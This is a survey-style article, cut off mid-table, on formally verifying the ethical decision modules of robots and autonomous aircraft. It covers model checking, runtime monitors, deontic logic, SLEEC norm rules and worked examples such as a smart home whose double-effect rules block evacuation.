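# Formal verification of ethical decision-making in autonomous systems: proofs, runtime monitors and deployed behaviour

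## Machines that reason about ethics, and what it means to verify them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a precise description of a system satisfies a precise requirement. Engineers use it on chip designs and safety-critical software. Machine ethics, a younger field, studies computers that reason about right and wrong. Since the 2010s, researchers have been combining the two by trying to prove properties of the component of a robot, vehicle or software agent that judges whether an action is ethically acceptable.

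Suppose an uncrewed aircraft loses its engine, and its planning software finds three places to land. One is a road with cars on it. Another is a field where the aircraft would probably hit a parked tractor. The third is an airfield that the aircraft can reach only by turning right, but the British Rules of the Air require left turns near an aerodrome unless a controller allows otherwise. The designers have ranked endangering people in advance as the worst wrong, damaging property as the next worst, and breaking the Rules of the Air as the least bad. By that ranking, the aircraft should head for the airfield.

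A mathematician could prove, for example, that the software never picks a landing site marked "dangerous to people" when the planner also offers one without that mark. Such a proof can't establish that the camera has spotted the cyclist on the runway, or that a tractor matters more than a traffic rule. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a system that ranks emergency plans for uncrewed aircraft in much this way. Its developers checked its choices against the ranking.

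### Implicit and explicit ethics

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent affects people without reasoning about ethics, like a digital watch that can help its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethics built into its design, like a cockpit alarm that warns of approaching ground or a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can handle ethical information about many situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

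An aircraft whose software forbids descent over roads would be an implicit ethical agent. The aircraft with the ranking is an explicit one, but only barely, because it ranks just three wrongs. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. The exact line doesn't matter for verification, as long as the program represents the ethical considerations as separate items that somebody can inspect.

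Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that an explicit ethical agent cannot decide its own criteria of right and wrong, so whoever develops or deploys it is responsible for its reasoning. That responsibility is a reason to verify the agent. Moor wanted to assess competence empirically, by comparing a robot's decisions with people's or by asking it for justifications. These methods build up evidence case by case. A proof can cover every case at once, but only after somebody has specified what counts as a correct decision, and people disagree on many ethical questions.

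Builders of explicit systems have taken two approaches. In a top-down design, people choose an ethical theory or a set of rules and program it in. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from examples. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, credit the distinction to Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) shows that each approach makes a large assumption. Top-down builders assume that people already know enough about ethics to write it down, and bottom-up builders assume that enough correctly labelled data exists.

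Hybrid designs mix the two, though people use the term for different designs. For Wallach and Allen, a hybrid agent starts with rules and then modifies them. For Dennis and Fisher, it might learn some inputs, such as how good or bad each outcome is, and then apply a fixed theory to them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) starts with a crowd-sourced list of features that people consider morally relevant. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with a symbolic rule check, for use in robotic manipulation.

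Top-down systems are generally the easiest to verify, because decades of work on proving programs correct carry over to them. But systems that learn their ethics may be verifiable too. GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, takes ethicists' judgements about which of two actions is better and learns a general principle from them. The principle is a set of inequalities over scores for features such as privacy and patient safety. Charisi and colleagues classify GenEth as bottom-up, but a verifier could treat those inequalities much like a handwritten rule. More generally, Dennis and Fisher wrote in a 2024 paper that existing techniques apply wherever a system learns an explicit representation of its ethics. If the ethics exists only in the weights of a neural network, verifying it means verifying the network, which is much harder.

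*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules fixed before deployment can fail to match ethical preferences, which differ between people and change over time. The wildlife disturbance that people will accept from a monitoring drone, for instance, may depend on the season. The paper proposes keeping legal and safety limits fixed and having the system negotiate the rest while it operates. If the paper is right, a proof completed before deployment can cover the fixed limits and perhaps the negotiating procedure, but not the preferences that result from the negotiation.

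### Where the decision module sits

Most designs in this literature put the ethical judgement in a separate component, here called the decision module. In the aircraft, perception software turns camera images and other readings into symbols such as "vehicles on road". A planner proposes routes to possible landing sites. The decision module applies the ranking to select a route, and the autopilot, which handles low-level control, flies it.

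*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) recommends formal verification for the high-level choices, mathematical analysis and simulated tests for the control system, and real-world tests for the hardware. This division works because the layers have different inputs. An aircraft can have infinitely many positions and speeds, but the decision module rarely needs the exact values. For example, it receives an alert only when fuel drops below some threshold. Because inputs like this are yes-or-no, the module faces a discrete set of situations that software can search through.

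Designers differ on how much power the ethical module should have. The first implementation, by Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, was an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons that could veto a proposed use of lethal force. ETHAN ranks the plans it receives. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue that vetoes are not enough, because a robot can also do wrong by failing to act when someone walks into danger. They add a planner that generates new options when inaction would violate a principle. Without such a planner, a module that only ranks plans may provably choose the least bad one, but the proof is worth less because all the plans it receives may be terrible.

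All of these designs also depend on translating sensor readings into symbols. Arkin's group stated that accurate target discrimination was a major assumption of their research, and their case studies supplied the relevant information in advance.

Researchers who want to verify a decision module often write it as a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions by explicit rules over its beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. A belief here is just an entry in the program's store of information, and it may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is currently pursuing. A rule for the aircraft might look like this, in a notation close to the one Fisher, Dennis and Webster use:

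```
Goal(land) : Belief(engine_failed), Belief(runway_reachable)
   <- Action(request_route),
      Goal(follow_route).
```

The top line gives the conditions: the agent has the goal of landing, and it believes that an engine has failed and a runway is reachable. The lines after the arrow give the response, which is to request a route from the planner and then adopt the goal of following it. In each cycle, the agent takes in new perceptions as beliefs, selects a rule whose conditions hold and carries out the response. Anyone who wants to know why the aircraft turned towards the runway can look up which rule fired and which beliefs triggered it, a record that a neural network does not provide.

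### Specifications, environment models and four methods

Verification begins with a specification, which is the requirement written in a formal language. The requirement must be precise enough for software to test any given run against it, as in "If the module selects a plan marked as dangerous to people, every plan on offer carries that mark." "Behave ethically" is too vague to test this way.

The proof also needs an environment model, which describes what the outside world may do. Fisher, Dennis and Webster assume as little as possible about that world. They work out which perceptions could reach the agent and have the verification software try every combination, so the result holds whatever the sensor readings are. The amount of computation grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no perceptions give 1,024 combinations each time the agent takes in new information.

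Because the model is so permissive, the provable results are modest. One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. This holds even if a survivor is under the rubble, out of reach of the sensors. If we also assume that the sensors accurately detect people and that the motors work, we can draw the stronger conclusion that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty. This conclusion is about the world rather than the robot's beliefs, which is what a rescue service would want, but it holds only as long as the assumptions do. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call this the assumption/guarantee style and describe it as a pattern that many specifications follow.

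Four methods recur in work on ethical machines. Two operate on a description of the system, usually before deployment, and two on the system while it runs.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | Executions it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model of the system and its environment, and a specification | Confirmation, or a counterexample: an execution that breaks the specification | Every execution of the model |
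| Theorem proving | Axioms and definitions that describe the system, and a property | A proof in which software has checked every step; a failed attempt may settle nothing | Every case that fits the axioms, even infinitely many |
| Runtime verification | A specification, and the trace (the recorded events or states) of the running system | A verdict: the specification holds, is broken or is still undecided | The one execution taking place, up to the present |
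| Runtime enforcement | A specification, and the actions the system is about to take | The same actions, or an altered sequence that satisfies the specification | The one execution taking place |

Model checking is an automatic search, while theorem proving usually needs a person to guide it. Both verify a description of the system, and the real system may differ from that description. Fisher, Dennis and Webster narrow this gap by having their model checker run the agent program itself instead of a separate model of it, though they still use a model of the program's environment.

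Runtime verification checks the real system as it runs, but covers only the executions it observes. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) explain that a model checker must determine whether a specification allows every possible execution of a system, while a monitor, the program that reads the execution trace, checks only the current one. This takes far less computation and requires no model of the system. Monitors are therefore useful for components whose inner workings can't be examined, although for some requirements no finite trace can give a firm verdict. Leucker and Schallhart also recommend using monitors alongside proofs, to check during operation what the proofs assume about the environment.

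A monitor of this kind only detects violations, so by the time it reports that the aircraft has turned towards the road, the aircraft has already turned. Enforcement is meant to act earlier. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes an enforcer as a wrapper around the system that anticipates a violation and prevents it by suppressing an action or inserting one on the system's behalf. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies such a wrapper to a humanoid robot that assists diabetic patients in rehabilitation.

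### Three claims that need separate evidence

Engineers who say they have verified an ethical robot could mean that the decision framework (the abstract rules for ranking options or ruling them out) has some desirable property, that the decision module (the software) implements that framework, or that the deployed machine behaves accordingly.

The small program in *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) shows how much these claims differ. The framework gives each ethical property a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program receives each candidate action with yes-or-no labels for the properties it violates. To compare two actions, it finds the highest priority at which their numbers of violations differ and ranks the action with fewer violations at that priority higher. So if an attacker asks where somebody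 is, the program ranks lying above telling the truth, because the truth would endanger a life and the lie violates only truthfulness. Designers can also declare a property "hard", so that any action violating it ranks below every action that violates no hard property. In the example program, non-discrimination is a hard property but protection of life is not.

The framework can prefer an action that endangers life to one that does not, even though life is its top priority. Given a rescue plan that uses a discriminatory criterion but endangers nobody, and a nondiscriminatory plan that endangers a life, the program prefers the second because it applies the hard rule before the priorities. Some institutions might want that result, and others would be appalled by it. Checking the code against the framework would not reveal this preference, because the code does exactly what the framework prescribes.

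It is much easier to check whether the code implements the framework, at least for a program this small. Six yes-or-no marks allow 64 profiles for an action, and so 4,096 ordered pairs of profiles. A laptop could compare the program's answer with the definition for every pair in a moment.

The behaviour of a deployed machine also depends on things outside the program, including whatever assigns the marks. Drechsler and Plump imagine an assistant that steers a user by misleading emotional pressure. If the software that interprets the conversation fails to classify this as manipulation, the program will correctly compare the options using a false description, and may well favour the manipulative one. The aircraft's camera could likewise supply a false description, and its autopilot may fail to fly the route that the module selects.

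For this reason Bremner and colleagues concede that no proof can guarantee that a robot will act well every time in an unpredictable world, "but we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". Fisher, Dennis and Webster had already defended a similar view. They argue that no model of the real world will ever be exact, and that people judge one another by a comparable standard, under which someone who has considered all the information available and competently made the safest choice they could has behaved safely. They add that safety cases for certifying crewed aircraft usually just assume that the pilot means well, whereas engineers can examine a software agent's choices in detail.

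Whether an agent acts for "the right reasons" depends entirely on its beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose a specification of the form "if the agent believes that achieving a goal will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends that goal." An aircraft whose camera has failed, and which never forms any belief about people on the road, satisfies this specification even as it glides down into traffic. Fisher, Dennis and Webster list the accuracy of an agent's beliefs as a separate subject for analysis, but their article deals only with the agent's choices.

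## Writing ethical requirements as formal properties

Even if all of an agent's beliefs are accurate, someone still has to specify what its choices must satisfy. "The agent always acts ethically" is too vague and hard to make precise. There is no consensus on the best-known case in machine ethics, whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to stop it killing five. Dennis and Fisher point out that if we can't define the correct output for one specific input, we have little hope of formalising a general property that covers every input.

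They propose two classes of property instead. One class covers whether the program correctly applies a given ethical theory. If the theory ranks options, this usually means proving that the program always picks the one ranked least bad. In Dennis and Fisher's example, a robot intercepts people walking towards danger, using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test code of ethics. They verified that whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law (protect yourself), every alternative broke the first law (do not let humans come to harm) or the second (obey orders).

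That result would hold no matter how poor Asimov's laws are as ethics. Properties in the other class therefore test whether the designers chose the right rules, using scenarios with an agreed answer. Dennis and Fisher checked that an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing would land on an empty public road only if no empty field was available. They compare the first class to verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, and the second to validation, which checks whether they built the correct system. A scenario check can cover every combination of circumstances within its scenario, but only for scenarios that someone has thought of.

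### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Temporal logic can describe what an agent does, using statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. Ethical rules describe what the agent ought to do, which may differ from what it does. Deontic logic adds an operator O for this, where O(p) means that p is obligatory. Then p is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, and permitted if its negation is not obligatory.

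In standard deontic logic, the oldest system, O(p) means that p is obligatory. It is true if p holds in every ideal alternative to the present situation, and there is always at least one such alternative. Therefore, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, and if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q). Together, these two principles fail when somebody breaks a rule, though each looks harmless.

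Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss a well-known example about the rules for a cottage. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, a fence is allowed. The rule about white paint is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force when someone has violated another obligation. Now suppose that a cottage far from the sea has a fence:

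```
1. O(no fence)        the ban
2. O(white fence)     the colour rule, because there is a fence
3. O(fence)           from 2, because a white fence is a fence
4. not O(no fence)    from 3, because nothing is both
                      obligatory and forbidden
```

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Rewriting the colour rule as O(if there is a fence, it is white) avoids the contradiction but makes the rule useless. No ideal world contains a fence, so the conditional is trivially true in all of them, whatever colour it names.

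Autonomous machines need rules of this kind because they will sometimes fail. A care robot should not enter a bedroom uninvited, but if it does, it should leave quietly. Leaving a room quietly implies having been in it, so writing both rules in standard deontic logic recreates the fence problem.

One response is to make the rules defeasible, so that a rule holds unless something overrides it. Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. They write each norm as a "weak constraint", which the solver can break for a penalty, and the solver minimises the penalties for the most important norms first. A fence inland then incurs a penalty instead of producing a contradiction, and the solver can still derive that the fence must be white. The ban and the colour rule both lapse by the sea. The same method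 handles a conflict between a promise to meet a friend for dinner and the need to take one's child to hospital. Standard deontic logic would make everything obligatory in this case, whereas the weighted version selects the hospital.

Hatschka and colleagues argue against treating white paint as an exception that makes a fence permissible, because this would lose part of the original duty. A white fence is still undesirable, only less so than a brown one. The priority program by Drechsler and Plump preserves a similar distinction. When it selects a lie that protects somebody's life, its output can still record the lie as a violation of truthfulness. In both systems, though, a person has to supply the priorities, and the logic provides no way to check whether they are the right ones.

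Another response is to add time. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) distinguishes a maintenance obligation, which the agent must meet at every instant while it is in force, from an achievement obligation, which the agent must meet only once in that period. A care robot must keep medical data private throughout its service, but it has to deliver lunch only once before the deadline. Adding time also removes some contradictions, such as the one between "do not break the vase" and "sweep up the pieces afterwards", which concern different moments. It doesn't remove the contradiction about the fence, because the ban and the colour rule apply at the same moment. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines both responses by adding temporal and deontic reasoning to answer set programming.

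### When the formula and the English differ

*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) adds "always", "eventually" and "until" to standard deontic logic. One axiom is that an ethical system is always fair, and one theorem is that a system that ever stops being fair will at some point violate ethics. At each instant the obligation operator works as it does in standard deontic logic, so the fence contradiction would reappear.

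Priya and Rao applied the logic to recorded decisions from COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and from a loan-approval system. For each system they wrote five properties and checked them with Z3, an automated solver. COMPAS failed three of the five and the loan system failed two. Priya and Rao state that they checked datasets of decisions, not the models that produced them.

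The formulas have a more serious problem. One COMPAS property is supposed to forbid labelling people as recidivists on the basis of sensitive attributes. Its formula is "not permitted (A → R)" for every individual, where A means that the system considers the person's sensitive attributes and R means that it labels the person a recidivist. Priya and Rao define "not permitted" to mean that the negation is obligatory, and the negation of "A → R" is "A and not R". The formula therefore requires the system to consider everybody's sensitive attributes and to label nobody a recidivist. In the data, A is true when a person's recorded race is African-American, so any dataset with even one white defendant violates the property, however fair the system is.

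The corresponding loan property has the same form, and would require every applicant to be a woman whom the system rejects. Another loan property is meant to ensure that every applicant gets a decision, but it requires only that the system "approves or does not approve". That is a tautology, so a system that never replied to anyone would satisfy it.

Failing this formula is not evidence that COMPAS is unfair, though it may well be. The loan property on equal treatment is better because it matches its English description. It requires the same outcome for any two applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. The loan data failed it, but the formula doesn't include gender, so the failure alone can't establish the gender disparity that Priya and Rao report.

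The solver can't detect mistakes like these because it receives only the formula. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) also compiles deontic temporal rules into logical constraints, for a mental health study that uses people's financial data. Its rules come partly from the study's own ethics review and data protection assessment. The people who do such reviews are well placed to notice a wrong rule if they can read it.

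### SLEEC rules

SLEEC rules are meant for readers like them. The name stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural", and the language resembles ordinary English closely enough for lawyers and ethicists to use. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate it with ALMI, a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of ALMI's rules governs reminders about meals. Suppose that its designers add a second exception, so that the rule becomes:

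```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
  unless userOccupied then RemindLater
  unless userUnwell then CallCarer within 5 minutes
```

Names that start with a capital letter are events, which happen at a moment. The others are measures, which the robot reads when it needs them. The event after "when" triggers the rule, and the event after "then" is the required response.

If several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority. A user who is neither occupied nor unwell gets the reminder within ten minutes, and one who is only occupied gets it later. If the user is unwell, the robot must call a carer, even if the user is also occupied. If the last two lines were swapped, a user who was both unwell and occupied would get a later reminder and no carer. Designers can also write an exception without a response, and if that exception takes priority, the rule requires nothing.

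This ordering suits exceptions that grow more serious. De Sanctis and colleagues, who run SLEEC rules on their rehabilitation robot, wrote a rule for patients who stop exercising. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. Under the exceptions, it encourages a patient who has done too few repetitions, asks about the patient's condition if it has already given encouragement, and finally suspends the session and alerts a nurse if the exercises have caused physical problems.

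SLEEC also handles contrary-to-duty cases. A designer can write "otherwise" after a response, followed by a fallback that takes effect if the robot misses the deadline. Under the semantics in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), a robot that misses the deadline but carries out the fallback has fulfilled the rule. This avoids the fence contradiction, but a robot that always relied on the fallback would count as fully compliant, so designers who care about the original duty need to count missed deadlines separately.

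### Finding conflicts and gaps

Rules can each look sensible but be impossible to follow together. Two of ALMI's original rules can conflict in this way. The smoke rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of an alarm. The fall rule requires a call within four minutes if somebody is lying on the floor, but forbids any call during those four minutes if that person does not assent.

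Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids one until minute four, so the robot has to break one of them.

The toolkit SLEEC-TK finds such conflicts automatically. It translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for interacting processes, in which a special event marks each tick of the clock. A model checker then compares the rules two at a time, looking for conflicts, where no robot could always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule guarantees obeying the other. SLEEC-TK can also check a robot's design against the rules. In an example that Calinescu and colleagues describe, engineers had let the robot finish its current task before responding to emergencies. The toolkit produced a trace in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the user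 fell, and called for help after five ticks instead of the permitted four.

Calinescu and colleagues resolve the smoke-alarm conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute, so that the robot always has time to call within two minutes of the alarm. But this change matters ethically, because a user's refusal now prevents a call for only one minute. After that, the rule neither requires nor forbids one. The tool can confirm that the new rules are consistent, but people have to judge whether one minute shows enough respect for a refusal.

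Comparing rules in pairs misses some problems. Feng and colleagues describe a robot that helps people dress. One rule requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. A second requires it to signal immediately that it will open them, with the same exception, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule is redundant, but only because the second and third rules together guarantee a faster response.

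Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines the whole set of rules at once by translating them into first-order logic and using a solver to search for traces. A rule is redundant if no trace obeys all the other rules and breaks that one. The same technique can detect rules that are too strict or too lax, if people also specify what the system is for and what it should avoid. The rules are too strict if no trace obeys them all and achieves the purpose. They are too lax if some trace obeys them all and still contains the unwanted behaviour.

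ALMI's fall rule turned out to be too strict in this sense. It forbade the robot to call for help unless the user assented, so the robot could never call for someone who was unconscious. Searching only for conflicts between rules would not reveal this problem, because no rules conflict. Calinescu and colleagues restrict the ban to users who are responsive and do not assent. The robot must therefore check whether the user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

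Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine case studies, including a drone that looks for tree diseases and a system that directs hospital patients through emergency triage. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, had written 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool's analysis took less than a minute per case study.

| Problem | Number found | Meaning |
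|---|---|---|
| Conflict in particular situations | 20 | In some circumstances, no behaviour satisfies all the rules |
| Redundancy | 8 | Other rules already guarantee what this one requires |
| Excessive strictness | 2 | The rules rule out one of the system's purposes |
| Insufficiency | 38 | The rules allow behaviour that somebody wanted to prevent |

These figures add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 62. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, so a careful manual review could miss it. Insufficiency was the most common problem by a wide margin, and about 60% of the changes people made to repair the rules added a new rule.

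This is good evidence that the tool finds real problems, but weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives. The evaluation had no control group, and the people who wrote the rules were co-authors of the paper, although the team kept them apart from the tool's developers. The tool also detects only some kinds of situational conflict, so finding none does not prove that none exists. A later paper, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), adds an editor for the rules and reports a preliminary study with eight stakeholders.

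The tools that check these rules can also contain errors. Feng and colleagues had proved their translation of SLEEC rules into logic correct, but *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) encoded the rules for a different solver and sometimes got different results. The differences revealed a few soundness bugs in the earlier encoding, including one that confused variables with the same name.

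Designers who don't use SLEEC face similar problems. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) write ethical rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement such as "the risk is high" can be partly true. They translate the rules into a graph and search it for missing, inconsistent and redundant rules, and for circular ones that could send the program into an endless loop.

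### The smart home that would not evacuate

A program can correctly apply a consistent set of rules and still produce a disastrous result. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that controls the lights and can tell people to evacuate. It ran on Juno, a system that can apply several ethical theories, and used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. If there was a fire at night, the designers wanted the house to turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave, but the program judged this impermissible.

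The model lists what causes what:

```
lights_on          if the house turns the lights on
people_can_see     if lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house if the house attempts an evacuation
                   and people_can_see
people_are_safe    if people_leave_house or there is no danger
```

The model assigns a utility of −1 to the lights being on, because they consume electricity, and +10 to people being safe. It specifies no other utilities, so we can take them to be 0. It also lists the intended consequences of each action. The house turns on the lights so that they will be on, and attempts an evacuation so that people will leave.

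The program permits an option only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself has a utility of at least 0.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least 0.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above 0.
4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

Another option is to both turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Neither action has a utility of its own, so condition 1 holds. Condition 5 also holds, because −1 and +10 sum to 9.

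Condition 4 fails, and Dennis and Fisher attribute the result to this. The program treats one thing as a cause of another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. Without the lights, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. The lights being on, a negative consequence, is therefore a means to a positive one.

But conditions 2 and 3 also fail. Condition 2 fails because the lights being on is an intended consequence with a utility of −1. Condition 3 requires an intended consequence with a positive utility, and the only other one, people leaving the house, has a utility of 0. The model assigns people's safety a utility of +10 but doesn't list it as an intended consequence.

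The house has no permissible alternative in the published model either. Doing nothing has no intended consequences and a total utility of 0, so it fails conditions 3 and 5. Evacuating in the dark fails both too, because nobody can see to leave. Turning on the lights alone has a total utility of −1, so it fails condition 5. Dennis and Fisher call their published example simplified, and the original may have included more utilities.

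Dennis and Fisher report that the team that built Juno could not agree on a solution. The two now lean towards treating electricity consumption as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that the −1 belongs to the consumption and the lights themselves have a utility of 0. The table shows the effect of this repair, and what happens if the designers also list people's safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation.

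| Condition | Original model | Cost moved to electricity use | Safety also intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not negative | Holds (0) | Holds (0) | Holds (0) |
| 2. No intended consequence negative | Fails (lights: −1) | Holds (0 and 0) | Holds (0, 0 and 10) |
| 3. Some intended consequence positive | Fails (highest: 0) | Fails (highest: 0) | Holds (10) |
| 4. No negative means to a positive consequence | Fails | Holds | Holds |
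| 5. Positive total | Holds (9) | Holds (9) | Holds (9) |

The proposed repair deals with conditions 2 and 4, but the house still does not evacuate because condition 3 fails. With the missing intention added, the house does evacuate, as long as the program follows Dennis and Fisher's wording of condition 2. Their formula for condition 2, however, requires every intended consequence to have a utility above 0. Even the fully repaired model fails under that formula, because the lights and people's departure both have a utility of exactly 0.

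It's also debatable whether moving the negative utility to a separate consequence is a legitimate repair. Electricity use does seem like a side effect of lighting a room, but the same reasoning can be applied to a variant of the trolley problem in which someone stops the trolley by pushing a person in front of it. We could say that the person's body stops the trolley, with a utility of 0, and that the death is a further consequence that stops nothing. Condition 4 would then allow the action, which the principle of double effect is supposed to condemn. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness: how closely must a harm be connected to the means to count as part of it? The program can't be used to settle this question, because its output depends on how the designers divided events into variables.

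### What stakeholders can and cannot sign off

Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample to some designers' argument that representing a system's values explicitly would make it correct by construction, because stakeholders could inspect and approve them. The smart home's values are that electricity costs a little, safety matters a lot and good ends do not justify bad means. Most people would approve all three, but few would notice that together they keep the house from evacuating. Dennis and Fisher missed this themselves when they wrote the model, and their later diagnosis names only one of the three conditions that fail.

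A proof that the program correctly implements the principle of double effect would not have helped either, because a correct implementation does not evacuate. A scenario property would have exposed the problem. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house always chooses to evacuate when there is a fire, day or night, regardless of other background facts.

But someone has to decide that the house ought to evacuate in a fire. That decision is easy, but it is harder to decide what the house should do when a person has fallen and refuses help, and logicians have no special authority on that question. Nor do they have special authority over the purposes and concerns that LEGOS-SLEEC needs before it can find gaps. In Feng and colleagues' case studies, stakeholders had to discuss whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. A solver can show that the rules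 allow this, but people have to judge whether it is a fault in the rules or a freedom that patients ought to have.

In the process that Calinescu and colleagues propose, ethicists, lawyers, users and engineers first identify principles, such as autonomy. For each principle they choose a concrete stand-in that the robot can detect, such as the user's assent, and then write rules about it. The developers of ALMI worked out its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. If the participants can't agree on a stable set of rules, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project and count this as a good outcome. Dyoub and Lisi likewise suggest that settling the values of one domain, in consultation with the people it affects, may be more practical than looking for a universal moral theory.

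None of this contradicts Dennis and Fisher, who object only to treating sign-off as sufficient. Stakeholders can judge a concrete outcome much better than a table of utilities. For example, they need no training in logic to reject a trace in which the house stays dark during a fire. It therefore makes sense to show them what the rules lead to as well as the rules themselves.

Even better workshops before deployment also can't elicit every relevant value, because some systems may learn their users' values only after they are in use. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could store what it learns as explicit rules, check them against standard scenarios while it operates, and flag any preference that seems contrary to standard ethics. Somebody would still have to choose the scenarios and decide what happens when a user insists on a flagged preference.

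## Model checking an ethical decision module

Once somebody has written an ethical requirement as a formula, a model checker can search for a decision that breaks it. Much of the published work on ethical decision modules uses Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program through all its possible executions, and lets engineers write formulas about an agent's beliefs and goals. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe the method behind these studies:

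1. Isolate the decision module and list everything that the rest of the machine can send to it.
2. Replace the rest of the machine, and the outside world, with a small program that can supply any combination of those inputs.
3. Run the search. AJPF gives the module one combination of inputs and follows it until the module finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined. It then goes back to the most recent input, tries another value, and carries on until no values are left.
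4. If engineers know something about how the inputs behave, add it as an explicit assumption and derive stronger properties from it.

The slides for Dennis's talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* give a very small example of a vehicle with two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow the path if you believe there is a path. The two beliefs can combine in four ways. The property to prove is that whenever the vehicle believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. This could fail only when the vehicle believes there is both an obstacle and a path, because both rules then apply. Many agent languages run the first applicable rule in the program, so the property holds if the programmer has listed the stopping rule first. If not, AJPF returns this combination as a counterexample. As with the earthquake robot described earlier, the property concerns only what the vehicle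 believes and attempts.

### The aircraft that ranks its plans

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied the method to ETHAN, the agent that ranks emergency plans for an uncrewed aircraft. They define an ethical policy as a finite set of principles, ordered by how bad it is to violate them. A principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. Principles can tie, but the agent must be able to compare any two of them. One policy in the study ranks harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property.

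ETHAN's developers assume that its ordinary rules, which follow the Rules of the Air, are ethical by default. The agent therefore uses its policy only when no ordinary rule applies, or when it has tried one and the rule has failed. It then requests new plans from an external planner, which marks each plan with the principles it might violate.

ETHAN compares plans in the same way as Drechsler and Plump's program: it prefers the one with fewer violations at the worst level where the two differ. An earlier paper from the same team, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, gives the example of an aircraft that is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. Higher numbers are worse:

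| Landing site | What the plan might violate |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot rule on low flying (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

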